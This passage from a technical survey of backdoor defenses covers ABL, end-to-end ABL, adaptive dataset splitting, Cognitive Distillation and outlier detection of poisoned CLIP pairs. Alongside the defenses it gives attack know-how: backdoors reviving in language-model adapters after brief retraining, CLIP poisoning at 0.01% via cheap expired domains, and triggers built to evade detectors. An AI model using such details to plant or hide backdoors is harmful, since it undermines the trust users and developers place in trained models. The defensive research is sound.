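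PAM did much worse than in its original paper. Zhu, Wei and colleagues attribute this to its reconstructed triggers, which work poorly when clean and backdoor features overlap. This can't easily explain the result for BadNets, a simple patch attack, where the attack success rate after later training was 58.10%, compared with 3.90% in the original paper.

The discrepancy for ANP is in the opposite direction. Its ASR for BadNets after later training was 3.60% in the 2026 test, whereas Min and colleagues had measured 100%. The repair lowered clean accuracy by almost four points in the 2026 test and by only 0.3 points in the earlier one, so harsher pruning may have removed more of the backdoor. A single result for one attack is weak evidence of how well a method keeps backdoors from returning.

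The reasoning behind BI-BAU starts from the change in parameters that installed the backdoor, $\theta_b-\theta_c$, where $\theta_c$ are the parameters of the clean model and $\theta_b$ those of the backdoored one. Ideally, the removal training should act along this direction, while ordinary pictures should depend on it as little as possible:

$$\nabla_\theta f(x_u)\parallel(\theta_b-\theta_c),\qquad \nabla_\theta f(x_c)\perp(\theta_b-\theta_c).$$

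Here $x_u$ is a picture used for removal and $x_c$ is a clean one. The defender has neither the trigger nor the clean model, so BI-BAU approximates this. It alters pictures so that they should activate the backdoor while keeping their original content, then trains the model on them with the correct labels.

BI-BAU lowered clean accuracy by about six points in this test. On a vision transformer, average accuracy fell from 95.17% to 87.11%, and later training brought the average ASR back up to 19.30%. On the ResNet-18, SIG's ASR still returned to 33.77%.

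Even the repair with the real trigger failed in one case. Refool's reflections reached an ASR of 70.80% after later training. Either the repair was incomplete or reflections are easy to learn from a few examples. If they are easy to learn, a return to a high ASR doesn't necessarily mean that the old backdoor survived.

*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* also tests altered triggers on traffic sign data. Its pruning method was slightly more vulnerable to them than SAU and about as vulnerable as FT-SAM. The altered triggers had an attack success rate (ASR) below 50% in half the cases.

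Similar tests on language and vision-language models suggest that the problem isn't limited to image classifiers. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026), a defense for language-model adapters (small sets of added weights) reduced the ASR to zero, but one pass over a few poisoned examples restored it to 100%. Clean models given the same training stayed at zero. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), the backdoor also returned quickly after fine-pruning and CLP. The paper's own method, OrthoPurify, which removes certain directions from the model's weights, slowed the return but didn't prevent it.

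None of these studies tested whether a backdoor removed by NAD comes back after later training. FT-SAM and FST, which also repair a model by fine-tuning it on clean pictures, both failed that test, so NAD would probably fail it too. The studies also didn't test Attention Relation Graph Distillation or the combination of unlearning with ordinary fine-tuning. For those two methods, the evidence covers only the original trigger.

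## Training a clean model on poisoned data

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), which Li and colleagues proposed in 2021, is for a company that trains its own model on data it can't fully trust, whereas removal methods start from a trained model that already has a backdoor. ABL needs no clean images and no knowledge of the trigger.

### Two observations about poisoned pictures

ABL starts from the observation that a model learns poisoned pictures faster than clean ones. For six of the nine attacks tested on CIFAR-10, the average loss on the poisoned pictures was almost zero after two epochs. The loss generally fell faster for attacks with a higher attack success rate (ASR). For BadNets, it also fell faster when more of the data was poisoned.

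ABL also relies on the trigger being tied to a single target class. If every picture with a checkerboard is labeled "airplane", the defender only has to break the link between the checkerboard and that label.

Li and colleagues found that deleting the pictures with the lowest loss after about five epochs doesn't work as a defense. Poisoned pictures have a low loss on average by then, but some still have a high loss and are missed, and the strongest attacks need only 50 or 100 poisoned pictures. Waiting longer doesn't help, because after about 20 epochs many clean pictures have a low loss too.

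### Isolating 500 pictures

ABL deals with this by holding back the clean pictures. For the first 20 of 100 epochs, it replaces the usual loss with one called *local gradient ascent*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LGA}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\operatorname{sign}\big(\ell(f_\theta(x),y)-\gamma\big)\cdot\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big].$$

The sign is $+1$ if a picture's loss is above the threshold $\gamma$ and $-1$ if it is below. With $\gamma=0.5$, the value used in the experiments, a picture with a loss of 2.0 contributes $+2.0$, so training lowers its loss as usual. A picture with a loss of 0.3 contributes $-0.3$, so training raises its loss back towards 0.5. The loss on clean pictures therefore stays near the threshold, while the loss on poisoned pictures drops so fast that it ends up well below it.

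Training should push the poisoned pictures back up toward the threshold too, but they stay below it, probably because the push from the cross-entropy loss shrinks as the loss falls. A picture with loss $\ell$ gets its label with probability $p=e^{-\ell}$, and the size of the push on that label's score is $1-p$. This is 0.26 at a loss of 0.3 but only 0.01 at a loss of 0.01, so training barely pushes back a picture that has fallen far below the threshold.

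After epoch 20, the defender isolates the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss. In the standard CIFAR-10 test, the attacker poisons 5,000 of the 50,000 pictures and the defender isolates 500.

With ordinary training ($\gamma=0$), only 26% of the pictures isolated in the BadNets test on CIFAR-10 were poisoned, compared with 100% at a threshold of 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5. The difference in learning speed is not enough by itself to isolate the poisoned pictures, because without a threshold most of it no longer shows in the losses by epoch 20. Li and colleagues got similar results when they replaced local gradient ascent with flooding, a regularization method that also stops the loss from falling too low.

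### How 500 pictures can cancel the other 4,500

Isolation leaves 4,500 poisoned pictures among the 49,500 that the defender treats as clean. ABL then switches to a second loss, *global gradient ascent*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GGA}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\hat{\mathcal{D}}_c}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\hat{\mathcal{D}}_b}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big].$$

Here $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_b$ is the isolated set and $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_c$ is everything else. Training lowers the loss on $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_c$, which is presumed clean, and raises it on $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_b$ without a threshold.

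This can work because the model learns the same rule from all 5,000 poisoned pictures, so raising the loss on 500 of them weakens the link between the checkerboard and "airplane" for the others as well. The other 4,500 still strengthen that link, but they have much less weight because the loss averages each set separately. The isolated set has a total weight of 1. The 4,500 make up one eleventh of the other set, so their total weight is about 0.09.

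Li and colleagues compared ABL with simpler ways of using the isolated pictures, with BadNets as the attack.

| Method | ASR with 1% isolated | ASR with 20% isolated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shuffle the labels of the isolated pictures | 99.98% | 30.23% |
| Relabel them with a model trained on the rest | 100% | 21.26% |
| Retrain from scratch without them | 100% | 11.21% |
| ABL | 3.04% | 3.04% |

Retraining failed when only 1% of the training data was isolated, because 4,500 poisoned pictures remained. With 20% isolated, it worked fairly well and had a clean accuracy of 86.02%, almost the same as ABL's 86.11%. The two ABL entries are identical, so the one in the last column is probably the 1% result repeated. Retraining is a reasonable choice for a defender who can find nearly all the poisoned pictures, but ABL has the advantage of needing to find only a few.

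With 500 pictures, shuffling the labels had almost no effect. This result, in the first row, contradicts the paper's introduction, which suggests that shuffling the labels of a small share of low-loss examples could easily break the link to the target class. The link isn't fragile, although having a single target class makes unlearning possible.

In the formula, the second loss replaces the first at epoch 20, but in the experiments the researchers first trained on all the data for another 60 epochs to restore clean accuracy. They used the second loss only for the last 20 epochs, at a very low learning rate. Because the model learns the backdoor before unlearning it, a few poisoned pictures in later training might bring the backdoor back, as they might in a repaired model.

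The unlearning step also works on a model that has already been trained. The researchers used Neural Cleanse to reconstruct the trigger, added it to 500 clean pictures and trained the model to unlearn them. This reduced the ASR of four attacks from 100% to between 0.12% and 5.33%.

### Results on ten attacks

On CIFAR-10, ABL reduced the average ASR over ten attacks from 97.73% to 7.69%, while Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) reduced it to 20.40%. The table gives the ASR after ABL on each dataset, with 10% of the training data poisoned. A dash marks a combination the researchers did not report.

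| Attack | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | ImageNet, 12 classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | 3.04% | 0.03% | 0.94% |
| Trojan | 3.81% | 0.36% | 1.47% |
| Blend | 16.23% | 24.59% | 21.42% |
| Dynamic | 18.46% | 6.24% | – |
| SIG | 0.09% | 5.13% | 0.18% |
| Turner's clean-label attack | 0% | – | – |
| Feature collision | 0.08% | – | – |
| Deep Feature Space Trojan | 5.33% | – | – |
| Latent backdoor | 0.06% | – | – |
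| Composite | 29.81% | – | – |
| Average ASR | 7.69% | 7.27% | 6.00% |
| Average clean accuracy | 84.76% | 95.25% | 86.87% |

Blend, Dynamic and Composite account for most of the remaining attack success on CIFAR-10. Without them, the average success rate would be 1.77%. Li and colleagues suspect that Blend is hard to defend against because its trigger mixes with the background and resembles natural features. They say the same of SIG, but ABL almost completely removed SIG on two of the three datasets. The explanation may fit Composite better, since its trigger combines ordinary image features.

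Learning speed doesn't explain the pattern either. Only SIG, feature collision and the latent backdoor took more than two epochs to reach almost zero loss, yet ABL left each with an ASR below 0.1% on CIFAR-10. The model learned Blend and Dynamic faster, but ABL left them with higher ASRs. Once the model learns the poisoned pictures fast enough for 500 of them to stand out, the outcome probably depends more on how well unlearning those 500 carries over to the rest.

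On CIFAR-10, ABL's average accuracy was over four points lower than the 89.12% of a model trained on clean data, so the abstract's claim that the two perform equally well is too generous for this dataset. ABL scored higher than the undefended backdoored models, which averaged 83.55%, but the comparison is uneven because ABL used data augmentation for 60 epochs and the undefended models used none. When the dataset contained no poison, ABL lowered accuracy by less than one point, which matters to a defender who doesn't know whether there has been an attack.

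The researchers also raised the poisoning rate while still isolating only 1% of the data.

| Poisoning rate | BadNets | Trojan | Blend | Dynamic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4.98% | 16.11% | 27.28% | 25.74% |
| 70% | 5.02% | 29.29% | 62.28% | 69.36% |

The weights in the second loss fit this pattern. Unlearning outweighs relearning by about 2 to 1 when half the data is poisoned, but by only 1.4 to 1 at 70%. BadNets stays near 5% at both rates, so the weights can't be the only factor. Li and colleagues reasonably reply that nobody should train on a dataset that is 70% poisoned, and low poisoning rates are a more realistic worry.

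### When the model learns the trigger slowly

In the original paper's test with 1% of the data poisoned, ABL left an ASR of at most 13.36% for six attacks and 0% for Turner's clean-label attack. Wu and colleagues got a very different result for Turner's attack in BackdoorBench. None of the 500 pictures that ABL isolated had the trigger when 5% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned, although all 500 did when the rate was 10%.

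At the 5% poisoning rate, 500 pictures chosen at random would have included about 25 poisoned ones. The poisoned pictures must therefore have had an unusually high loss, whereas ABL assumes their loss is unusually low. This fits Turner's attack, which makes the poisoned pictures harder to recognize. ABL then unlearns 500 clean pictures and leaves the backdoor in place.

The good result at 10% may also be a special case. Each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training pictures, which is 10% of the training set, so if the rate refers to the whole dataset, every picture of the target class had the trigger. The trigger would then identify the class perfectly, and the model would likely learn it first.

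Wu and colleagues confirm that models learn poisoned pictures faster than clean ones in most of their tests, and that the effect grows with the poisoning rate and the strength of the trigger. But in some tests with BadNets, the loss fell more slowly on poisoned pictures than on clean ones, although the attack eventually had a high success rate. They suspect that data augmentation damages the small trigger patch and slows the learning. If so, a defender should switch off augmentation when isolating pictures, as Li and colleagues did.

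Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023) independently tested ABL on CIFAR-10 in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* and got more favorable results. ABL left an average attack success rate of 2.1% across six attacks, including 1.6% for Blend, 5.1% for Dynamic and 1.3% for Turner's attack. The attacks poisoned 5% of the data, except Turner's, which poisoned 25% of the target class.

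These are ABL's best results from a search over its settings, and a real defender couldn't run that search without knowing the trigger. Even with the best settings, clean accuracy fell from 93.6% to 84.1% for WaNet, from 93.8% to 82.7% for Refool and from 94.4% to 86.6% for Turner's attack. Gao and colleagues attribute the losses for WaNet and Refool to clean pictures in the isolated set, which the model unlearns along with the poisoned ones.

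It is less clear how much the settings matter. Wu and colleagues found that changing one of ABL's main settings had little effect, but they tested only BadNets and Blend with 5% of the data poisoned. ABL may be easy to set up only for attacks that suit it.

### End-to-end training with a second head

ABL isolates its 500 pictures only once, so it can't correct a mistake later. *End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version that repeats the selection after every epoch. The first author is Yujing Jiang of Melbourne, not Yu-Gang Jiang.

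The network has an extra classifier, or *head*, attached to its early layers. If the trigger is easier to learn than the real content, a shallow network should be enough to learn it, so this second head should pick up the backdoor before anything else. Training has four steps:

1. Train the second head on all the data for two epochs.
2. Score each picture by how fast its loss has fallen in the second head. Put the fastest 20% in a suspect set $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_p$ and the rest in $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_c$.
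3. Take the fastest 1% of all pictures and find the label that the second head predicts for them most often, which is presumably the attacker's target. Give these pictures the label that the main head considers most likely apart from that one. They form the corrected set $\mathcal{D}^*$.
4. Train both heads, then repeat from step 2 after each epoch. At the end, discard the second head.

If $\ell_k$ is a picture's loss in epoch $k$, its score $s$ after $n$ epochs is

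$$s=\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac{\ell_{k+1}-\ell_k}{k^2}.$$

The score adds up the changes in a picture's loss, dividing later changes so that early drops count more. A more negative score is more suspicious. For example, a poisoned picture whose loss goes from 2.3 to 0.3 to 0.1 scores $-2.0-0.2/4=-2.05$, while a clean one whose loss goes from 2.3 to 1.8 to 1.5 scores $-0.5-0.3/4\approx-0.58$.

With $h_1$ for the main head and $h_2$ for the second, the total loss is

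$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{\hat{\mathcal{D}}_c}\big[\ell(h_1(x),y)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\hat{\mathcal{D}}_p}\big[\ell(h_2(x),y)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^*}\big[\ell(h_1(x),y^*)\big],$$

where $y^*$ is the corrected label. For CIFAR-10, the main head trains on 40,000 pictures with their original labels and 500 with corrected ones. The second head keeps learning the backdoor from the 10,000 suspects, so it can go on detecting it.

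Across nine attacks on CIFAR-10, this version left an average ASR of 5.83%, compared with 8.58% for the original ABL. Clean accuracy was 86.14%, compared with 85.48% for the original. ASR fell most for Blend, from 16.85% to 8.95%, and Dynamic, from 18.83% to 12.15%. For Composite, it fell only from 29.28% to 25.64%. On GTSRB, the ASR for Blend fell from 25.81% to 12.18%.

The method depends on relabeling. Without the 500 relabeled pictures, the average ASR on CIFAR-10 was 8.11 points higher. Relabeling works even when the new labels are wrong. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned pictures already have the correct label, so any change makes it wrong, but the change still breaks the link between trigger and target. The ASR for both clean-label attacks stayed at or below 0.25%.

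The remaining weakness is that some poisoned pictures are never flagged as suspect. The top 20% contained 94.4% of the poisoned pictures for Dynamic and 91.6% for Composite, which would leave 280 and 420 of the 5,000 in the main head's training data. The same table also lists the share of the supposedly clean set that is actually clean, which implies 640 and 1,120 instead. The two columns can't both be right, but even the lower numbers are large, since Jiang and colleagues report that fewer than five missed pictures noticeably raised the ASR. With more than 20% of the data poisoned, the method would certainly miss some, whereas the original ABL could still work to some extent at 50%.

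Jiang and colleagues also tested their method on time series, such as heart recordings, using three attacks on three datasets. The average ASR ranged from 3.07% to 6.52% with their method and from 4.23% to 9.44% with the original ABL. The hardest attack to stop was the generative one that Ma and three of the same co-authors had published a year earlier, which still succeeded 16.89% of the time on a dataset of spoken digits. *TimeGuard* (2026) extends training-time defense to forecasting, where the model predicts future values instead of a class.

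### Training without the suspicious labels

Other methods keep the pictures but ignore labels that might be false. A model can still learn something about dogs from a poisoned picture of a dog if it isn't trained on the false label "airplane".

The method in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* first learns features from all the images without labels. It then trains the final layer on all the labels, picks out the images whose labels seem trustworthy, and continues training with the labels removed from the rest. According to Gao and colleagues, training the final layer on every label is why the method failed completely against some attacks, including Dynamic, which had a 100% attack success rate on CIFAR-10.

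Gao and colleagues avoid this step in their own method, *adaptive dataset splitting*. It assumes that the defender has ten clean pictures per class, or 100 for CIFAR-10. The model learns from a clean pool with labels and from all other pictures without them. The clean pool grows in three stages:

- For 60 epochs, the defender gradually adds the pictures with the lowest loss in each class.
- For the next 30 epochs, the pool contains the half of the dataset with the lowest loss, regardless of class.
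- For the last 30 epochs, the defender also looks for clean pictures that are hard to learn.

A low loss is a sign of a clean picture here, not a poisoned one as in ABL, because this model hasn't learned the backdoor. If a picture of a dog with a checkerboard is labeled "airplane", the model predicts "dog" and its loss is high.

Unusual clean pictures have a high loss, as poisoned ones do, so the last stage tells the two apart by how fast the model learns them. After each epoch, the defender copies the model and trains the copy for one epoch on all the pictures with their labels. The loss drops almost to zero on poisoned pictures but much less on unusual clean ones. The defender adds the pictures with the smallest drop to the clean pool and throws the copy away, so the backdoor never enters the real model. Without this stage, clean accuracy was only about 80%.

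The table gives averages over six attacks, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset | No defense | ABL, best settings | Decoupled training | Adaptive splitting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% (94.2%) | 2.1% (88.7%) | 17.0% (91.5%) | 1.1% (93.3%) |
| GTSRB | 99.9% (97.4%) | 0.6% (95.9%) | 33.4% (90.8%) | 0.1% (97.0%) |
| ImageNet subset | 90.1% (80.0%) | 0.5% (80.2%) | 18.4% (82.0%) | 0.3% (82.7%) |

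Adaptive splitting lowers the attack success rate (ASR) only slightly more than ABL does, but it keeps accuracy on CIFAR-10 almost five percentage points higher, and it used the same settings for every attack. Training took about three times as long as one run of ABL, but less time than searching for ABL's best settings.

The method can fail if some of the 100 supposedly clean pictures are poisoned. With one to three poisoned pictures among them, the ASR stayed at or below 4.1% for the four attacks tested. With four, it rose to 99.9% for Blend and 98.9% for Turner's attack. A defender who can't find 100 trustworthy pictures in the dataset can take them from another dataset. With 100 pictures from ImageNet, the method kept the ASR on CIFAR-10 at 3.5% or less.

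In *Mellivora Capensis*, Pu, Chen and colleagues (2024) propose a method that needs no clean pictures to start with and doesn't depend on learning speed. They observe that small perturbations are less likely to change a backdoored model's predictions for poisoned pictures than for clean ones. The defender uses this to find a few clean pictures, makes the model unlearn them and trains it again on the rest. The resulting model responds mainly to the backdoor, much like the exposed models used with neuron pruning, so any picture it misclassifies is probably clean. The defender trains a new model on the misclassified pictures, then relabels the poisoned ones and adds them for further training. In their own tests on four datasets, Pu and colleagues report an average ASR of almost 0% for eight attacks, including three designed to evade existing defenses.

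### Which observation still holds

Wu and colleagues' gradient measurements in BackdoorBench show why models usually learn poisoned pictures faster than clean ones. For the Blend attack, the poisoned pictures produced larger gradients that pointed in more similar directions, because they all train the model toward one class. But when only 0.1% of the data was poisoned, there were too few poisoned pictures to dominate the updates. Models therefore don't learn every working backdoor faster than the clean data, since the speed depends on the number of poisoned pictures and the strength of the trigger.

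An attacker might try to suppress the tendency. Li and colleagues left such attacks to future work, saying that nobody yet knew how to design one without controlling the training. Gao and colleagues tried one against their own defense, adaptive splitting. Using a clean model, they optimized a trigger so that poisoned pictures would produce small gradients and clean pictures large ones. The attack had an ASR of 99.8% without a defense and 1.4% against adaptive splitting. They think the trigger didn't carry over well from the model they optimized it on to the one they attacked. This is some evidence that triggers that a model learns slowly are hard to make, but the defense's designers ran the test, and it didn't involve ABL.

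The assumption of a single target class is weaker, because the attacker can choose several. Li and colleagues tested ABL only with one target at a time. If ten triggers each covered 1% of CIFAR-10, or 500 pictures, as in the group's later multi-trigger study, the 500 pictures that ABL isolates could all contain the triggers that the model learns fastest. Unlearning those pictures would do little about the other triggers, especially if they had different targets. The end-to-end version depends even more on a single target, since it looks for one suspicious label and corrects only that.

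Of the two observations, the one that models learn poisoned pictures faster has held up better. Learning speed doesn't reliably identify poisoned pictures during ordinary training, particularly with clean-label attacks and low poisoning rates. It works better when measured, as in adaptive splitting, on a temporary copy of a model that hasn't yet learned the backdoor.

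## Detecting poisoned samples in a dataset

Retraining without the poisoned pictures works well if the defender can find nearly all of them. A detector scores every picture in the dataset, and the defender removes the most suspicious ones before training a new model. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that detection is ill-defined without some assumption about the data or the attack. Isolation by low loss, for example, assumes that models learn poisoned pictures faster. Ma and his co-authors have since built detectors on two other assumptions. One is that a model needs less of a poisoned picture than of a clean one to make its prediction. The other, for models trained on captioned pictures, is that poisoned pictures lie far from their neighbors in the model's feature space.

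### The smallest part of a picture that matters

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023) introduce *Cognitive Distillation* in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image*. The defender trains a model on the suspect data, then looks for the smallest part of each picture that keeps the model's output the same. For a clean picture of a dog, this part should include much of the dog. If the picture has a checkerboard in the corner and is labeled "airplane", the checkerboard alone may be enough to keep the output the same.

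To find this part of a picture $x$, the defender optimizes a mask $m$ that has a value between 0 (drop) and 1 (keep) for each pixel:

$$\min_m\ \|f_\theta(x)-f_\theta(x_{cp})\|_1+\alpha\|m\|_1+\beta\,\mathrm{TV}(m),\qquad x_{cp}=m\odot x+(1-m)\odot\delta.$$

The first term keeps the model's output on the reduced picture $x_{cp}$ close to its output on the original. The second makes the mask small, and the third makes it smooth by penalizing differences between adjacent pixels. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the three. Dropped pixels take a random color $\delta$, which changes at every step. If they turned black instead, the mask would leave out the black squares of a checkerboard, because dropping them would not change the picture.

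The score is $\|m\|_1$, the sum of the mask values, and a low score suggests that the sample is poisoned. A mask that keeps only a 3×3 checkerboard scores 9, while one that keeps a dog covering 300 pixels scores 300.

Huang and colleagues first examined 11 attacks on CIFAR-10. Eight of them have triggers that cover the whole picture, yet the masks were small and scattered. To check that the model needed so little, they trained new models on poisoned pictures containing only the part of the trigger inside the mask. For those eight attacks, this reduced the trigger to about 40% of the picture. The attack success rate (ASR) of the full trigger hardly fell, and for three attacks it rose slightly.

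### Results on twelve attacks

The main test used 12 attacks, three datasets and six network architectures, with 5% of the data poisoned. The table gives the average AUROC, where random guessing would score 50%.

| Detector | Sign of poisoning | Training pictures | Test pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cognitive Distillation | small mask | 96.45% | 94.90% |
| Frequency (CIFAR-10 only) | unusual frequency components | 84.62% | 82.51% |
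| Low loss | fast learning | 83.61% | – |
| Activation clustering | separate cluster of features within a class | 82.60% | 73.21% |
| STRIP | prediction survives overlaid images | 78.61% | 75.96% |
| Spectral Signatures | unusual features within a class | 63.83% | 49.58% |

Cognitive Distillation had no bad average result, though it was not the best detector for every attack. Its lowest average on training images was 88.96%, against an attack that changes the image's style. STRIP scored 58.08% on the same attack.

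The averages hide failures on some networks. Against BadNets, the AUROC was 100% on a ResNet-18 but 74.10% on a deeper ResNet. Average precision, roughly the share of flagged pictures that really are poisoned, was only 12.78% on the deeper network, compared with about 5% for flagging pictures at random. Average precision against Blend on GoogLeNet was 9.30%. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell in advance which network detection will work on.

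The assumption may fail when the attacker's label depends on the picture's content. Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) argue in *FLARE* that triggers are not always simpler to learn than real content. Their counterexamples are all-to-all attacks, which give each picture the label of the next class, and untargeted attacks, which give random labels. An all-to-all attack still needs the model to recognize the dog, so the smallest sufficient part should include some of it. Hou and colleagues illustrate this with Grad-CAM, a different way of finding the regions a model relies on, so their evidence about Cognitive Distillation is indirect. Their own method collects unusual activations from every layer of the network and looks for a compact cluster.

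### Biases in face data

A model can also make a prediction from a small part of a clean picture. Huang and colleagues used this to look for biases in CelebA, a public collection of faces with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "blond hair". They trained a classifier for each label and selected the 0.5% of pictures with the smallest masks. They then compared how common every other attribute was in the selection and in the whole collection:

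$$s(j,i)=\frac{P_{ij}-P_j}{\max(P_j,\,1-P_j)}.$$

Here $P_j$ is the share of all pictures that have attribute $j$, and $P_{ij}$ is the share of pictures selected for classifier $i$ that have it. If 15% of all pictures showed people with blond hair but 90% of those selected for the gender classifier did, the score would be $0.75/0.85\approx0.88$.

For gender, blond hair and heavy makeup scored highest, which matches a bias other researchers had already found in CelebA. Brown and black hair had strongly negative scores. Huang and colleagues take this to mean that gender is hard to predict for people with those hair colors, but a mostly blond selection would contain few such people anyway. Beards were also strongly linked to being male, and arched eyebrows to makeup.

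These scores show which attributes are common in pictures that are easy for a classifier, but not that the classifier uses those attributes or makes mistakes because of them. So they are more useful as a list of things to check than as a measurement of bias.

### How a few hundred pictures can poison CLIP

CLIP learns from pictures with captions instead of class labels. One network turns each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another does the same for each caption. Training makes the embeddings of a matching pair similar and those of mismatched pairs different. To classify a new picture, the user compares its embedding with those of captions such as "a photo of a banana".

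An attacker can backdoor a CLIP model by adding a trigger to some of the training images and giving them captions that mention, for example, bananas. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) reproduced an earlier finding by Carlini and Terzis that poisoning 0.01% of the image-caption pairs is enough for an attack success rate of 100%. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, they compare this with the 1% to 10% that attacks on ordinary classifiers generally need.

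The difference is smaller in number of pictures. The dataset, CC3M, still had 2.3 million pairs available, so 0.01% is about 230 pictures, close to the 250 in the BadNets example on CIFAR-10. The number of times the trigger appears in training may matter more than its share of the data. The model also learns a very consistent rule from the poisoned pairs, since the pictures share a trigger and the captions share a keyword. Huang and colleagues didn't test these explanations separately. Most of the less conspicuous triggers they tried needed about 0.1%.

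Large caption datasets are often lists of web links, so an attacker can poison them cheaply by buying expired domains and replacing the pictures. According to earlier work that Huang and colleagues cite, poisoning 0.01% of such a dataset would cost about $10, and poisoning 0.1% would cost about $10,000.

### Poisoned pairs as outliers

Poisoned images share a trigger, so CLIP places them close together and far from clean ones. The defender trains a CLIP model on the suspect data, draws random batches of 2,048 image-text pairs and compares each image's embedding with its 16 nearest neighbors in the batch. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, any one batch leaves out most of the poisoned images. A poisoned image's nearest neighbors are therefore usually clean and far away, which makes its neighborhood sparse.

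One of the scores that Huang and colleagues tested is the *simplified local outlier factor* (SLOF). If $d_k(q)$ is the distance from picture $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbor and $\mathrm{NN}_k(q)$ is the set of its $k$ nearest neighbors,

$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac1k\sum_{o\in \mathrm{NN}_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}.$$

If a picture is 0.8 away from its 16th-nearest neighbor, and each of its neighbors is 0.4 away from its own 16th-nearest neighbor, the picture scores 2. A related score, *dimensionality-aware outlier detection* (DAO), raises each ratio of distances to the power of the estimated local dimension of the data. With a dimension of 3, the same picture would score 8.

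At a higher poisoning rate, each batch contains more poisoned images, which can become each other's neighbors. At 5%, a batch contains about 100 of them, but SLOF still had an AUROC of 99.87%. At 10%, its AUROC fell to 63.00%, and using 256 neighbors instead of 16 raised it to 99.99%.

The table gives results for CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder. The last column shows the attack success rate (ASR) after the defender removed the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and retrained CLIP from scratch.

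| Attack | Poisoning rate | AUROC, Cognitive Distillation | AUROC, DAO | ASR before | ASR after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch | 0.01% | 97.17% | 99.86% | 100% | 0% |
| Patch, captions unchanged | 0.07% | 48.68% | 97.06% | 95.0% | 0% |
| Photo filter | 0.1% | 98.33% | 99.62% | 78.7% | 9.6% |
| WaNet | 0.1% | 99.19% | 99.85% | 83.8% | 0.5% |
| Blend | 0.1% | 99.64% | 99.88% | 75.9% | 0.6% |
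| SIG | 0.1% | 99.06% | 99.69% | 67.3% | 0.2% |
| Three triggers, one target | 0.1% | 99.34% | 99.67% | 79.5% | 0.6% |
| Three triggers, three targets | 0.1% | 95.33% | 98.76% | 74.7% | 15.0% |

Even with an AUROC above 99%, most of the pairs a defender removes are clean. Catching 95% of the pictures with the patch also flags 0.28% of the clean ones, so the defender removes about 6,400 clean pairs along with about 220 poisoned ones. This loss hardly matters, because removing 10% of the data lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. However, these small CLIP models were only about 17% accurate on ImageNet to begin with. Many of the removed pairs were useless anyway, such as placeholder pictures with a notice that an image is no longer available.

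Cognitive Distillation did well against most attacks here, but only because Huang and colleagues reversed its score. In CLIP, they found that poisoned pictures had larger masks than clean ones. The better direction for the score also varies between networks, so a defender wouldn't know which to use. Against the patch on a vision transformer, the reversed score had an AUROC of 8.40%, so the original score would have reached 91.60%.

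The outlier scores also performed worse on the vision transformer. DAO's AUROC was 84.50% for Blend and 70.82% for the patch with unchanged captions, though that attack's ASR was only 19.0%. The plain distance to the 16th neighbor had an AUROC of 99.68% for Blend, so dividing by the neighbors' distances can make detection worse. Huang and colleagues suggest using a ResNet-50 to clean the data and then training any other network on the cleaned data.

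Scoring all of CC3M took about 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 GPUs, compared with 4.1 hours for low loss and 11.2 hours for Cognitive Distillation. The 15 minutes don't include training the CLIP model that supplies the embeddings, which takes about 100 GPU-hours, or roughly a day on the same four GPUs. Retraining on the cleaned data takes about as long. CC3M is also small for a web dataset, and some contain billions of pairs.

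### A birthday cake that acts as a trigger

When Huang and colleagues ranked the original CC3M pictures by outlier score, they found a group of similar pictures with the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". The group had 798 pictures, about 0.03% of the dataset, which is more than the patch attack needs.

They suspected that these pictures had accidentally created a backdoor. They used a version of Neural Cleanse to reconstruct a trigger for that caption, then pasted it onto ImageNet pictures. The trigger worked 92.38% of the time on their own model and 98.92% of the time on a public model released by OpenCLIP, an open-source project. For comparison, two triggers made the same way for "a photo of great white shark" worked only 45.37% and 13.09% of the time.

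However, the comparison favors the cake, because the search for its trigger started from one of the birthday cake pictures, while the search for the shark triggers started from random noise. Some of the cake trigger's success may simply come from pasting a recognizable cake onto another picture. Starting the shark search from a photograph of a shark would have been a fairer test. The repeated pictures are clearly an anomaly worth removing, but the evidence that they created a backdoor is weaker than the success rates suggest.

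### Making poisoned and clean pictures look alike

Spectral Signatures and activation clustering both rely on *latent separability*, the assumption that poisoned and clean images of the target class form separate clusters in the model's features. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) designed two attacks to break this assumption without controlling the model's training.

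The attacker puts the trigger on a set of pictures but changes the labels of only some of them, for example to "airplane". The others keep their correct labels, so the model can't simply learn that the trigger means "airplane" and also has to use the rest of the picture. This should make the features of poisoned and clean pictures overlap. The correctly labeled pictures also weaken the backdoor, so the attacker uses faint, varied triggers in training and a stronger one at test time.

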